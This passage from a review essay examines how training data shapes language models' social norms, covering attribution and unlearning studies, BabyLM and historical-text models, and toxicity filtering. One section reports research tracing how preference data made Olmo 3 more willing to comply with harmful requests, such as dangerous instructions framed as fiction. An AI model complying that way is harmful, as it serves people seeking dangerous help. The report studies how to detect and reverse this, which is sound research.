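So the method can find documents that matter for SocialIQA, though the effect is small. The check is weaker evidence about which topics matter, because it only compared documents on the same topic. A high-scoring page about mining, for example, was compared with other pages about mining, not with pages about friendship. In a separate set of runs, the researchers made the model forget 2,000 random documents from one topic at a time. Forgetting documents about education and jobs did the most damage on average and lowered the SocialIQA score by 2.7 points, but for many topics the harm was no greater than from forgetting random documents from the whole corpus. Ai2 rightly warns against concluding that developers should simply add more literature.

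A model that has unlearned a set of documents also differs from one that was never trained on them, which might have learned the same things from the rest of the corpus. Unlearning can damage a general skill, such as following a conversation, along with whatever the model learned about people from the documents. Training a second model without them would be a better test, but very expensive.

### Moral questions and other people's minds

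Matlin and colleagues also ran the attribution on a wider set of tests. Several concerned morality, and others concerned *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know, want and feel.

Olmo 3 did poorly on some of these tests, which leaves little ability to trace. It scored 57% on a moral test called ETHICS, where guessing would give 50%, and only 43% on the part about justice. It did better on MMLU's questions about morality and the humanities, scoring 53% where guessing would give 25%. The odd group came first for these questions too, but the other 19 groups in the top 20 were all documentation, academic writing or structured data such as tables. Attribution therefore suggests that answering exam questions about morality has more in common with knowing facts than with understanding a social situation like Maria's. A developer who used such an exam to choose training text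 might well choose the wrong text for teaching everyday manners.

SimpleToM, a theory-of-mind test, separately measures whether a model can infer a character's state of mind and whether it can apply that inference. The model answered 69% of the state-of-mind questions correctly, but did no better than chance when asked what the character would do or whether the behaviour was reasonable.

The unlearning result closest to social norms comes from another test, ToMBench. Three of its parts test whether the model can take a hint, explain why people in a story say things they don't literally mean, and recognise a *faux pas*, a remark someone shouldn't have made. Making the model forget text about social life lowered its accuracy on these parts by about 12 points (interval 4 to 21) on the main measure, while making it forget science text had almost no effect. Forgetting social-life text also didn't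 harm the model's ability to track people's false beliefs, so the damage was fairly specific. This is some of the best evidence in the study that a particular kind of text supports sensitivity to norms, though it rests on only nine measurements.

Attribution had given social life only a middling score for this test, so someone relying on attribution alone would have overlooked the topic that did the most damage when forgotten. Across the 24 topics, there was almost no relation between how highly attribution ranked a topic and how much damage forgetting it did.

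### Matching the wording

A simpler way to trace an answer is to search the training data for the same words. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study of how moral judgements differ between languages, did this with OLMo-2-32B, an earlier model from Ai2. It used a tool called OLMoTrace to find passages in 26,382 of the model's English answers to moral questions, including its explanations, that also appear word for word in the training text. Of the matching documents, 96.4% came from pretraining, 0.8% from midtraining and 2.8% from post-training.

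Pretraining supplies by far the most text, so common phrases will mostly match there whatever the subject. The 96.4% therefore doesn't show that the model learned almost all of its morality in pretraining. To learn anything about morality from it, we would need to know the figure for answers about another subject, such as cooking.

The matches are also a poor guide to which documents influenced the model's answer. Suppose the model writes that revealing John's plans would be "a breach of trust". The search might return a legal blog that uses the phrase, although the model could have learned it from thousands of other pages. A story about a ruined friendship that never mentions trust might have affected the answer far more, and the search would miss it. Farid and colleagues note that matches don't establish that a document caused a judgement.

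Only about 3.1% of the words in the answers were part of a match, and the share was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. The matches occurred mostly in the reasoning rather than the final decision. The model evidently wasn't copying stored verdicts, and whatever it learned about morality must have been more general than particular sentences.

Post-training can be important even with a share of 2.8%, because preference training can change which of two familiar answers a model gives without teaching it new phrases. Reblitz-Richardson's two assistants had the same pretraining but differed in whether they acted on their own judgements.

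### Tracing bad behaviour to single examples

Post-training data is easier to trace, because there is less of it and each preference example includes a label showing which answer the model should favour. *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* (Ai2, September 2026) describes one such project, in which Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, examined the preference data for Olmo 3.

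Preference training made Olmo 3 more capable in general, but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this change to examples in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The people who assembled the data surely didn't intend this effect. The researchers then tested targeted changes to the data to try to restore the refusals while keeping the other improvements.

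Unlike SocialIQA, this work concerns whether a model follows norms, since the model either helps with the harmful request or doesn't. It also fits the hypothesis about correction, with the unwelcome implication that a model can learn from bad corrections as well as good ones.

Goodfire's method can predict from the data, before training, what preference training will strengthen, so it can find behaviour that nobody thought to test for. It revealed that training had made Olmo 3 more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. This behaviour is harmless, but no safety test would have included it, and a harmful one could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

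The most direct way to check such a trace is to change the examples and train again. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* studied a harmful behaviour that arose during OLMo 2's preference training. The researchers ranked the examples and took the top 30,000. They removed these in one version and swapped the preferred and rejected responses in another, then repeated the preference training from the same starting point. This avoids the main weakness of unlearning, because the new model has never trained on the original examples.

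Tracing may work less well for broad habits than for narrow ones. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to change broad behaviours by removing the example conversations that attribution methods picked out. The methods ranged from simple classifiers of the model's internal activity to another language model that read every document. Removing the chosen examples often changed the behaviour less than removing random ones. A plausible explanation is that thousands of ordinary conversations each teach a little of a broad habit, so a model can learn it from whatever remains. Discretion and courtesy are probably broad habits too, in which case no short list of documents will account for them.

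## Models trained from scratch on children's language or historical text

Researchers have also trained models from scratch on restricted text, which avoids having to remove anything a model has already learned. They have mostly done so for reasons other than studying norms. The BabyLM programme gives models about as much language as a child hears, partly to study how children learn to speak. Other researchers have trained models only on text from before a certain year, to study the past or to test how well a model can predict later events.

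A model trained on too little text should have weak norms, so it might be unable to judge whether it is rude to tell a friend that you hate her dress. A model trained on billions of words from before 1914 should instead reproduce the definite views of that period on what women ought to wear.

### A child's ration of text

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to train the best model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The larger limit is more than a child hears by age 13.

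Only 5% of the BabyLM corpus is speech addressed to children, despite the programme's name. Film subtitles make up 31% and Wikipedia 25%, more than half of that from the Simple English edition. The rest is adult conversation, subtitles from educational videos, children's stories and older books. Because BabyLM models are trained on a little of most kinds of text, we can't infer from their failures what happens to a model trained without fiction or without dialogue.

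The corpus isn't especially wholesome either. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026), an automatic classifier labelled 3.1% of the corpus's sentences as toxic, compared with 0.95% in a reconstruction of the books and Wikipedia articles used to train BERT.

Many entrants in the competition ordered their training text, for example from simple to difficult, but Warstadt and colleagues report that this mostly failed to help. This is mild evidence against the ordering that Aydin and colleagues propose for "raising" a model. However, the competition tested grammar and general language understanding, and an order that doesn't improve grammar might still affect the values a model learns.

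### Moral judgements after ten million words

In *Mini Minds*, Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023) trained two models on the 10-million-word corpus and tested them on ETHICS, the moral test on which Olmo 3 did little better than guessing. Before the test, they trained Bebeshka, which has 16 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), further on labelled examples from each part of it. They gave Zlata, which has 66 million, only 15 worked examples. The table compares the models' accuracy, in percent, with published scores for two much larger models.

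| Part of ETHICS | Bebeshka | Zlata | RoBERTa-large | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 64.6 | 50.7 | 56.7 | 15.2 |
| Duties | 71.4 | 49.6 | 60.3 | 15.9 |
| Virtues | 74.1 | 72.0 | 53.0 | 18.2 |
| Which outcome is more pleasant | 69.0 | 50.3 | 79.5 | 73.7 |
| Everyday morality | not tested | 53.3 | 90.4 | 73.3 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that their small models generally beat the larger ones on the parts made of short sentences. The GPT-3 column makes this doubtful. A score of 15% on yes-or-no questions would mean that GPT-3 did far worse than guessing. The published scores for the first three parts probably use a stricter rule, which gives a model credit only if it answers every question in a related group correctly. Guessing would get all four questions in a group right one time in 16, or 6% of the time, so GPT-3's 15% would be better than chance. If the small models'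 scores count single questions, as they appear to, the first three rows can't be compared across models. In the last two rows, where the scoring looks the same, the larger models did better.

Zlata scored within about three points of guessing on everything except virtues. Each virtues question pairs a description with a trait, and the model must answer whether the trait fits, such as whether "caring" describes someone who never harms his friends. Each description comes with one trait that fits and four that don't, so a model that always answered "no" would get about 80% of individual questions right. Zlata's 72% therefore isn't evidence that it learned to recognize virtues. We would expect these results from a model with weak norms.

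Bebeshka did better, but it had also been trained on labelled moral judgements, so its score doesn't show how much its earlier training on children's stories and subtitles helped. One could test this by using the same labelled examples to train a copy that had not been pretrained.

Proskurina and colleagues suggest that the small models did well because of the speech in their corpus, which includes short sentences, one-word replies, remarks to children and commands. This is plausible, since parents do tell children not to hit each other. But they didn't remove any of this text and train again, so they have no evidence that it made a difference. Only about 440,000 of the corpus's 10 million words are speech to children, and it would be easy to replace them with the same amount of conversation between adults. The one-word replies might also have helped for a reason unrelated to morality, because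 a model trained on short replies could be better at matching a sentence with a trait.

### Manners in conversation

Conversation has its own norms, several of which the philosopher Paul Grice described as maxims, such as telling the truth, keeping to the point and giving as much information as the other person needs. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) adapts a 1996 experiment in which children heard one puppet ask a question and two others answer it, then had to pick out the puppet that gave the silly answer. For example, when a puppet asked "Do you like my dress?", one replied "It's pretty" and the other "I hate it".

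The original experiment had 25 of these conversations. Askari and colleagues used GPT-4 to write more, checked them by hand and ended up with 2,250. They counted a language model as correct if it gave the suitable answer a higher probability than the unsuitable one, after allowing for length. The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over four BabyLMs for each amount of text. OLMo-1B is an early Ai2 model trained on 3 trillion tokens.

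| Maxim | BabyLMs, 10 million words | BabyLMs, 100 million words | OLMo-1B | Children aged about 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say enough | 48 | 58 | 76 | 58 |
| Don't say too much | 47 | 59 | 83 | 78 |
| Be truthful | 69 | 74 | 83 | 100 |
| Be relevant | 61 | 70 | 84 | 100 |
| Be polite | 63 | 64 | 67 | 93 |

Models trained on more text did clearly better on four of the maxims, as expected if a small corpus leaves norms weak. Politeness scores hardly improved, even though OLMo-1B was trained on about 300,000 times as much text as the smallest BabyLMs and was also larger. One BabyLM trained on only 10 million words scored 80% on politeness, well above OLMo-1B.

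A lack of text evidently doesn't explain the models' low scores on politeness. People in films and on forums often say they hate things, so training on more of their conversations doesn't necessarily make the polite answer more probable. The children had an easier task in this respect, because the experimenter asked them which answer was wrong. The models were given no such question, so their scores may understate what they learned about politeness. The comparison with children is also rough, because it includes only eight of them.

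### Training on dialogue alone

If norms are learned by taking part in conversation, a corpus of pure dialogue might be unusually valuable. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 135 million parameters on 10 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. They split the transcripts into groups of three consecutive turns and kept the speaker labels. In a typical example, a child says "all gone", the mother asks where the kitty is, and the child says "all gone" again.

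The researchers then gave the model a parent's remark and two possible replies, the child's real one and a random one of the same length. The model ranked the real reply higher about 64% of the time, compared with 58% for a baseline trained on the whole BabyLM mixture. The researchers had left out replies that repeated the parent's words, so matching words alone wouldn't identify the real one. The model scored 56% on a standard grammar test, where guessing gives 50% and the baseline scored 72%. It also did worse than the baseline on a simpler grammar test that used only words found in the children's transcripts.

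Dialogue therefore helped the model match replies to remarks, but made its grammar considerably worse. The baseline differed in its training method as well as its text, so dialogue may not fully explain either change. Further training on pairs of real and random replies raised the 64% to 68%, but didn't improve grammar. When another language model wrote the "real" replies, the gain was less than one point.

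Padovani and colleagues did not test norms. A reply can fit the conversation and still be rude or dishonest, such as a child's "no!" when asked to share. Matlin and colleagues' tracing study linked conversational text to better answers about people in social situations. Recognising which reply fits may be part of the reason, but knowing which reply is acceptable takes much more than that.

### Models that have read only old text

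Historical text is scarce by modern standards, but there is still far more of it than a child hears. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained their model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court cases. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, collected 54 billion tokens for TypewriterLM, almost all from books in Harvard's library. *GPT-1900 (D26, 22B tokens)* describes a smaller model trained only on text from before 1900. Willison (2026) reports that Trip Venturella trained Mr. Chatterbox on 28,035 Victorian books. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a similar model trained on classical Chinese.

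| Model | Text ends | Amount of text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 | 1.3 billion characters | 1 billion |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 2.9 billion tokens | 0.3 billion |
| GPT-1900 | before 1900 | 22 billion tokens | 1.7 billion (3.3 billion in a larger version) |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion tokens | 7.2 billion |
| talkie | 1930 | 260 billion tokens | 13 billion |

To enforce a cutoff date, researchers first discard documents dated after it, then look for modern material inside the remaining ones. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. They also built a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) from the old text to keep out modern vocabulary. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise phrases that were too recent and discarded the documents containing them.

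Catalogue dates can be wrong, though. Harvard's catalogue dates a periodical by its first issue, so it dates every volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives* to 1789. An early version of TypewriterLM could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues think it learned about the act from a later volume.

Liu's Chinese books had no dates. He first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty because his surname matched the dynasty's name. The resulting corpus contained very little from after 1644, apart from some stray material from the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Liu then had a language model classify about 9,600 books by title, catalogue entry and opening words, and deleted paragraphs that mentioned later emperors' reigns or modern scholars.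 When he searched the cleaned corpus for signs of later text that he hadn't used in the cleaning, he still found at least four books that were probably too recent and 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924.

### Testing for leaks

One test measures how badly a model predicts descriptions of historical events. A model that gives a 100-byte description (roughly 100 letters) a probability of 1 in 2^160 has a surprise of 160 / 100 = 1.6 bits per byte. TypewriterLM's base model averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones, whereas a modern Llama model's surprise was about the same for events from most decades. Liu measured surprise relative to a modern model because some passages are harder to predict than others. By that measure, Lüshi-1840's surprise was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for those up to 1820.

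Liu also trained smaller versions on different corpora. Adding court records and books from after the cutoff increased the amount of text by only 2.7% but reduced the rise from 33% to 16%. The two versions predicted the record about equally well up to the 1810s and differed only from the 1820s on, the first decade the added records cover. So a small amount of text can clearly affect what a model learns about a particular period. But Liu's tests did not detect the contamination he had already found by searching the corpus.

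Luo and colleagues also asked the models about 1,744 events. One chat version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some correct detail for 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of later ones. The 0.1% is weaker evidence that the model lacks later knowledge, because it recalls so few earlier events too. Under a looser rule that didn't require the year, talkie knew something about 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of later ones. Levine and colleagues found that talkie knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

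All these tests check for facts, which are easier to date than norms. Suppose a publisher in 1985 reissued a Victorian novel with an introduction condemning the novel's treatment of servants. If the introduction mentions no recent event, a model could learn a modern attitude from it and still pass every test. Levine and colleagues list editorial introductions among the ways that later text gets into historical training data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that modern social values may have leaked into their model too, and that finding them would require prompting the model for particular answers and judging each one.

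### How chat training brings the present back

A model trained on old books still needs post-training, but ordinary example conversations would teach it modern social norms along with the conversational format. Levine and colleagues therefore began talkie's post-training with questions and answers made from period sources, including cookbooks, encyclopedias, letter-writing guides and an 1859 etiquette manual. These examples in effect gave the model direct instruction in the norms of its period.

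The later stages of talkie's training used modern models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's replies, and training pushed talkie towards the preferred ones. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Talkie then trained on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues say that such feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to the period, and a smaller version wrote in the style of internet lists after this stage. The feedback could unintentionally pass on modern ideas about what is offensive in the same way.

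TypewriterLM's chat training was stricter. Every word of an answer had to come from a particular old document, apart from grammatical words such as "the". This keeps out modern vocabulary but doesn't guarantee period attitudes, because modern models helped choose which answers to keep. If those models favored inoffensive answers, TypewriterLM could learn modern social norms even though the answers used only Victorian vocabulary.

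This makes it hard to tell what the old text taught. A base model gives the purest evidence, but it answers questions badly. Talkie's base model could date and describe only 2.9% of the events before its cutoff, compared with 34.5% for its chat version. The chat version will give fuller answers about divorce or flogging, but a researcher won't know how many of the opinions in them came from Claude.

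### Period attitudes

The reports on talkie, TypewriterLM and Lüshi-1840 warn about the models' attitudes but don't measure them or give examples. Levine and colleagues say that talkie reflects the culture and values of its texts and may offend people, and Luo and colleagues give a similar warning about TypewriterLM. Liu warns specifically about Lüshi-1840's views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. TypewriterLM's corpus includes trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, which would be a natural source of ideas about punishment, but they make up only 0.07% of the text, and Luo and colleagues did not ask the model about punishment.

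The model was asked to define nine words whose meanings changed during industrialisation. It described a coach as a vehicle drawn by two horses, and a train as a row of cars behind a locomotive. So it uses at least some words as people did in the period its training text comes from, but this is far from showing that it shares their moral views.

Attitudes are also hard to score. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked three experts whether a model's answers could have come from a writer in 1914. The experts agreed 79% of the time, but they judged many answers plausible, so they would have agreed fairly often by chance. They found the task difficult and had to decide, for example, how ethnocentric an answer had to be to suit 1914.

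Underwood and colleagues tested whether a modern model could imitate the period's writing without special pretraining. Telling GPT-4o the date and giving it up to 20 passages from the time did not work. An automatic judge dated most of its writing to the twenty-first century, but dated the writing of GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, to the right period. GPT-1914 was less coherent than GPT-4o but much better at matching the style of the time. In this case, the choice of training text mattered more than model size for style, but not for coherence.

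Fine-tuning a small version of GPT-4o on period passages made its style convincing to the automatic judge. The researchers then chose subjects that people understood differently before 1914, such as foreign countries and diseases, and showed experts one real passage alongside answers from three modern models. The experts picked the real passage 56% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. The fine-tuned model had learned the period's style faster than its outlook, which suggests that norms from pretraining can remain after a model's style changes. But the experts may also have noticed factual mistakes, and the test doesn't distinguish their effect from that of modern attitudes.

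### Telling weak norms from dated ones

If we grade answers by today's standards, a model that has learned social norms weakly can score about the same as one that has learned dated norms. Suppose we write 100 yes-or-no questions about conduct. On 60 of them, such as whether to keep a promise, people in 1913 would have given the same answer as people today. On the other 40, such as whether a wife needs her husband's permission to take a job, most would have given the opposite answer. The table shows how three hypothetical models might score.

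| Invented model | Correct where the periods agree (of 60) | Correct where they differ (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little text | 30 | 20 | 50% |
| Plenty of text from before 1913 | 54 | 4 | 58% |
| Plenty of modern text | 54 | 36 | 90% |

The first two models have similar totals, but the one trained on too little text answers at random throughout. The historical model has learned the norms of its time as well as the modern model has learned ours, and it answers 90% of the questions correctly by the standards of 1913. Rewording the questions would also help distinguish the first two models, because a model that answers at random will often change its answer.

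Real historical models would give less clear results, because they also have too little good text to train on. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from machine-scanned old books as from copies typed out by people, or about 70% after some simple cleaning. Mr. Chatterbox is a small model trained on Victorian text, so if it gave a strange answer about servants, we couldn't tell whether its size or its training text was responsible. Comparing models with different cutoffs can be just as ambiguous. *GPT-1905* describes a sister model of GPT-1900 that was trained on five more years of history, but also on nearly twice as much text.

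A model's score also depends on how the test is worded. Luo and colleagues took questions about what happens next in everyday scenes and had a modern model rewrite them in 1800s prose. The score of TypewriterLM, a historical model, rose from about 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. So a historical model could fail a test of norms partly because the questions are in modern English.

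Experiments on BabyLMs best separate the effect of the training data's content from the effect of its quantity. Trhlik and colleagues measured how often a model found a stereotyped sentence, for example about women or an ethnic group, more probable than its opposite. In one experiment, they added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the corpus 59% larger and the model clearly less biased. Adding the same number of unchanged copies hurt performance on language tests just as much as adding the reversed ones, but reduced bias only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the content of the new sentences. Removing toxic sentences also reduced bias more than removing the same number of harmless ones.

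Across nine BabyLMs, those that were better at language tended to be more biased (a correlation of 0.83), and larger models showed a similar pattern. A small model that seems free of prejudice may therefore just have learned very little. These results are only indirect evidence about norms, because a stereotype is a belief about what people are like and not a rule about how to treat them.

For historical text, the best available comparison is between talkie and its "modern twin", a model of identical design that Levine and colleagues trained on web pages with the same amount of computing. Talkie did about as well on basic language and arithmetic but worse on knowledge, and removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the knowledge gap. If both base models were given a test like the invented one, in old and modern wording, any difference on the questions where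 the two periods' norms differ would be hard to attribute to model size. Levine and colleagues have not published scores on norms for either model.

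## Removing toxic text before training

Trhlik and colleagues' small models became less biased when the researchers deleted toxic sentences from the training text. Many developers of larger models also delete such text, reasoning that a model that has never read an insult is unlikely to write one. The contrast hypothesis predicts a drawback, because a learner who has never seen a norm broken may not know exactly what it forbids.

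The simplest filter discards any document that contains a word from a list of banned words. The alternative is to score every document with a toxicity classifier and discard those above a threshold.

### Less abuse, worse recognition

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, on different versions of two corpora. To filter for toxicity, they used the Perspective API, a classifier trained on people's ratings of online comments. They tested whether each model wrote toxic text when prompted and, after a little more training on labelled examples, whether it could recognise toxic text. The table shows the results for C4, a corpus of web pages, relative to a model trained on all of it.

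| What the researchers removed | Text left | Writing toxic text | Recognising toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Documents scoring above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Documents scoring above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Documents scoring above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Documents with a banned word | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

Stricter filters made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. So filtering weakened the models' knowledge of social norms and helped them follow those norms only in a narrow sense. A model that has read hardly any insults may avoid them simply because it hasn't learned to write them.

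Models trained on filtered text could still learn to recognise most abuse, but they were worse at recognising disguised abuse. With the strictest filter, the score on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. On one round of DynaHate, which contains examples chosen to fool classifiers, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6.

A smaller corpus doesn't explain this. Longpre and colleagues also tried a filter that kept text resembling books and Wikipedia. This removed more than half of C4 but improved recognition by 1.8%. The models also wrote about 10% more toxic text, which makes sense given that books in the second corpus, the Pile, had the most profanity, along with some of the best prose. Removing books from the Pile took away only 7% of the text but reduced toxic writing by 6.2% and recognition by 1.3%. Removing chat logs, emails and subtitles, about 1%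 of the text, changed both by less than half a percent. Models may therefore learn what abuse looks like partly from fiction, although the books included nonfiction too.

Each result comes from a single pretraining run, so the smaller differences could be noise. Perspective both filtered the training text and scored the models' writing. A model trained on text with low Perspective scores will tend to write text that also scores low, even if some of what it writes would insult a human reader.

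### What filters remove along with the abuse

C4 is normally filtered using a list of banned words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the documents this filter removed. The list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The filter removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, probably because a long document is more likely to contain a banned word. Only 31% of the removed documents were in clusters that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

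The filter also removed documents in some dialects of English much more often than others. It discarded 42% of documents labelled as African American English, 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those labelled as white-aligned English. A program assigned these labels by estimating dialect from wording.

The 42% figure is less reliable than it looks. The program behind it was trained on tweets, and in *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language to check the documents it picked out of C4. Only 23% of its highest-confidence documents contained recognisable features of the dialect. Many of the documents it picked out were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so removing part of the 42% was no loss. However, Deas and colleagues also counted particular grammatical constructions, such as "he running"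 for "he is running", and found that the filter made all of them rarer.

Newer filters have a similar bias. Deas and colleagues tested 16, and 13 were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American Language. Most of the 16 favored transcripts of ordinary conversation over rap lyrics and tweets, but such transcripts are scarce online. At least 12% of the documents labelled as African American Language in filtered C4 overlapped with hip-hop lyrics. When the native speakers found features of the dialect in a document, they judged about half the time that no native speaker had written it. Some of those documents came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. A model trained on this text could easily misrepresent how the dialect's speakers treat one another.

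Filters can also treat text differently depending on whom it mentions. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked at sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. A list of sexual words flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly higher share of the sentences that mentioned cisgender people. All four filters missed nearly 3,000 sentences that a separate moderation model classed as toxic or demeaning. Two linguistics students said they would keep 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read, but the sample deliberately included many on which the automatic systems disagreed.

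These losses matter for norms because whether a word is offensive often depends on who says it and to whom. Dodge and colleagues give the example of a reclaimed slur, which people find less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white speaker. A model needs to read both uses to learn this, but a word list deletes both. It also deletes replies that quote an insult to explain why it hurt. The filter can therefore remove a violation, the correction and the reason for it, while keeping insults that use polite words.

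### Why reading abuse might make it easier to prevent

Longpre and colleagues mostly tested models before any post-training meant to make them polite. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after such post-training. They suspected that a model trained on toxic text would be ruder at first but easier to correct.

The argument concerns how models represent concepts. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in this space. A model has to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and some overlap.

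Li and colleagues define the *entanglement* of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j, measured by |v_i · v_j|, where v_i and v_j are the concepts' directions, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 when the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 when another concept's direction lies along the same line.

Suppose toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with medical language. Pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity would also push it 8 units away from medical language, which may make its answers about medicine worse. With an overlap of 0.2, it would move only 2 units away from medical language.

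Some entanglement is unavoidable. With N concepts in M dimensions, where N is greater than M, the most entangled concept must have an entanglement of at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). For 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, this is √(8 / 44), or about 0.43. (The best possible arrangement of 12 directions in 4 dimensions actually has a maximum overlap of 0.5, so the true minimum is a little higher.)

Li and colleagues chose these numbers to match a toy experiment. They trained tiny models, with only four internal dimensions, on four distinct sequences from each of three artificial sources. The average entanglement was around 0.8, well above the minimum. When one source supplied less data than the others, its sequences were more entangled. As the researchers added data from that source, the entanglement fell towards the average.

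By analogy, a model trained on filtered text has few toxic examples to learn from, so its representation of toxicity may overlap heavily with those of more common concepts. Adding toxic text should then give toxicity a more distinct direction.

### The 4chan experiment

To test this on a real language model, Li and colleagues pretrained several versions of OLMo-1B. The training data for each version contained the same amount of clean text from C4, but the share of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, varied from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

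Training on 4chan posts did little harm to general ability. With the total amount of training text held equal, models scored 31.2% on the MMLU exam questions when none of the text came from 4chan and 32.8% when 20% of it did. Guessing would give 25%. This is less surprising given *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which reports that a large enough model, trained for long enough, did better on unfiltered web text than on filtered versions of it. That study looked at low-quality text in general, not toxicity.

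Li and colleagues then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful answers. They also tried *steering*, which shifts the model's internal activity, while it writes, away from the direction associated with toxicity. For post-training, they tried supervised fine-tuning on example answers and preference training.

The table shows toxicity on ToxiGen prompts, scored by Perspective from 0 to 100. It also shows the models' average loss on ordinary web text, where a higher number means worse predictions.

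| Treatment | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean text only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

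The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering lowered its toxicity score to 16.3 with almost no loss of general ability. After strong steering, the clean model still scored 19.8 and had become clearly worse at predicting text.

The benefit was large for preference training, which lowered toxicity to 27.5 in the model trained on data that included 4chan but only to 38.9 in the one trained on clean data. For supervised fine-tuning, the benefit was under two points. Preference training pairs a better answer with a worse one, and perhaps a model learns more from that comparison if it has already learned to recognize what is wrong with the worse answer. This would fit the contrast hypothesis, but Li and colleagues didn't test the explanation.

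Adding more 4chan data reduced toxicity only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan data and rose at higher percentages. After preference training, it was 33.9 with 5%, 27.5 with 10%, 26.9 with 15% and 29.3 with 20%. This smooth pattern is harder to attribute to luck than a single difference between two models.

A third option, besides removing toxic text or including it unchanged, is to label it. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) did this in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, for example by adding a note to each passage stating whether it was toxic. This reduced the probability of toxic writing by up to 61% without lowering accuracy on five standard tests. When Li and colleagues tried the method, toxicity on ToxiGen fell to 19.0, close to the 16.3 of the weakly steered 4chan model. On a second set of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts, the method did much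 worse than that model, scoring 30.1 against 20.1.

### How far to trust the result

The evidence that 4chan data made toxicity less entangled is weaker than the evidence that it made the model easier to correct. Li and colleagues could not measure entanglement in OLMo-1B, because nobody knows how many concepts such a model represents. They instead measured how well simple classifiers could detect toxic text from the activity of different parts of the model. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan data than with none, and the classifiers did especially well on more parts of the model. This shows that the model represented toxicity more clearly, but that could happen even if toxicity overlapped with other concepts as much as before.

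The losses in the table also fit poorly with the entanglement argument. If toxicity overlapped less with everything else in the 4chan model, steering that model should have had milder side effects. Strong steering lowered the probability of a typical correct token by about a quarter in the clean model and by almost half in the 4chan model. Perhaps the same setting pushes the 4chan model harder. In that case the 4chan model still offers the better trade-off, because it needs only weak steering, but we don't know that entanglement is the reason.

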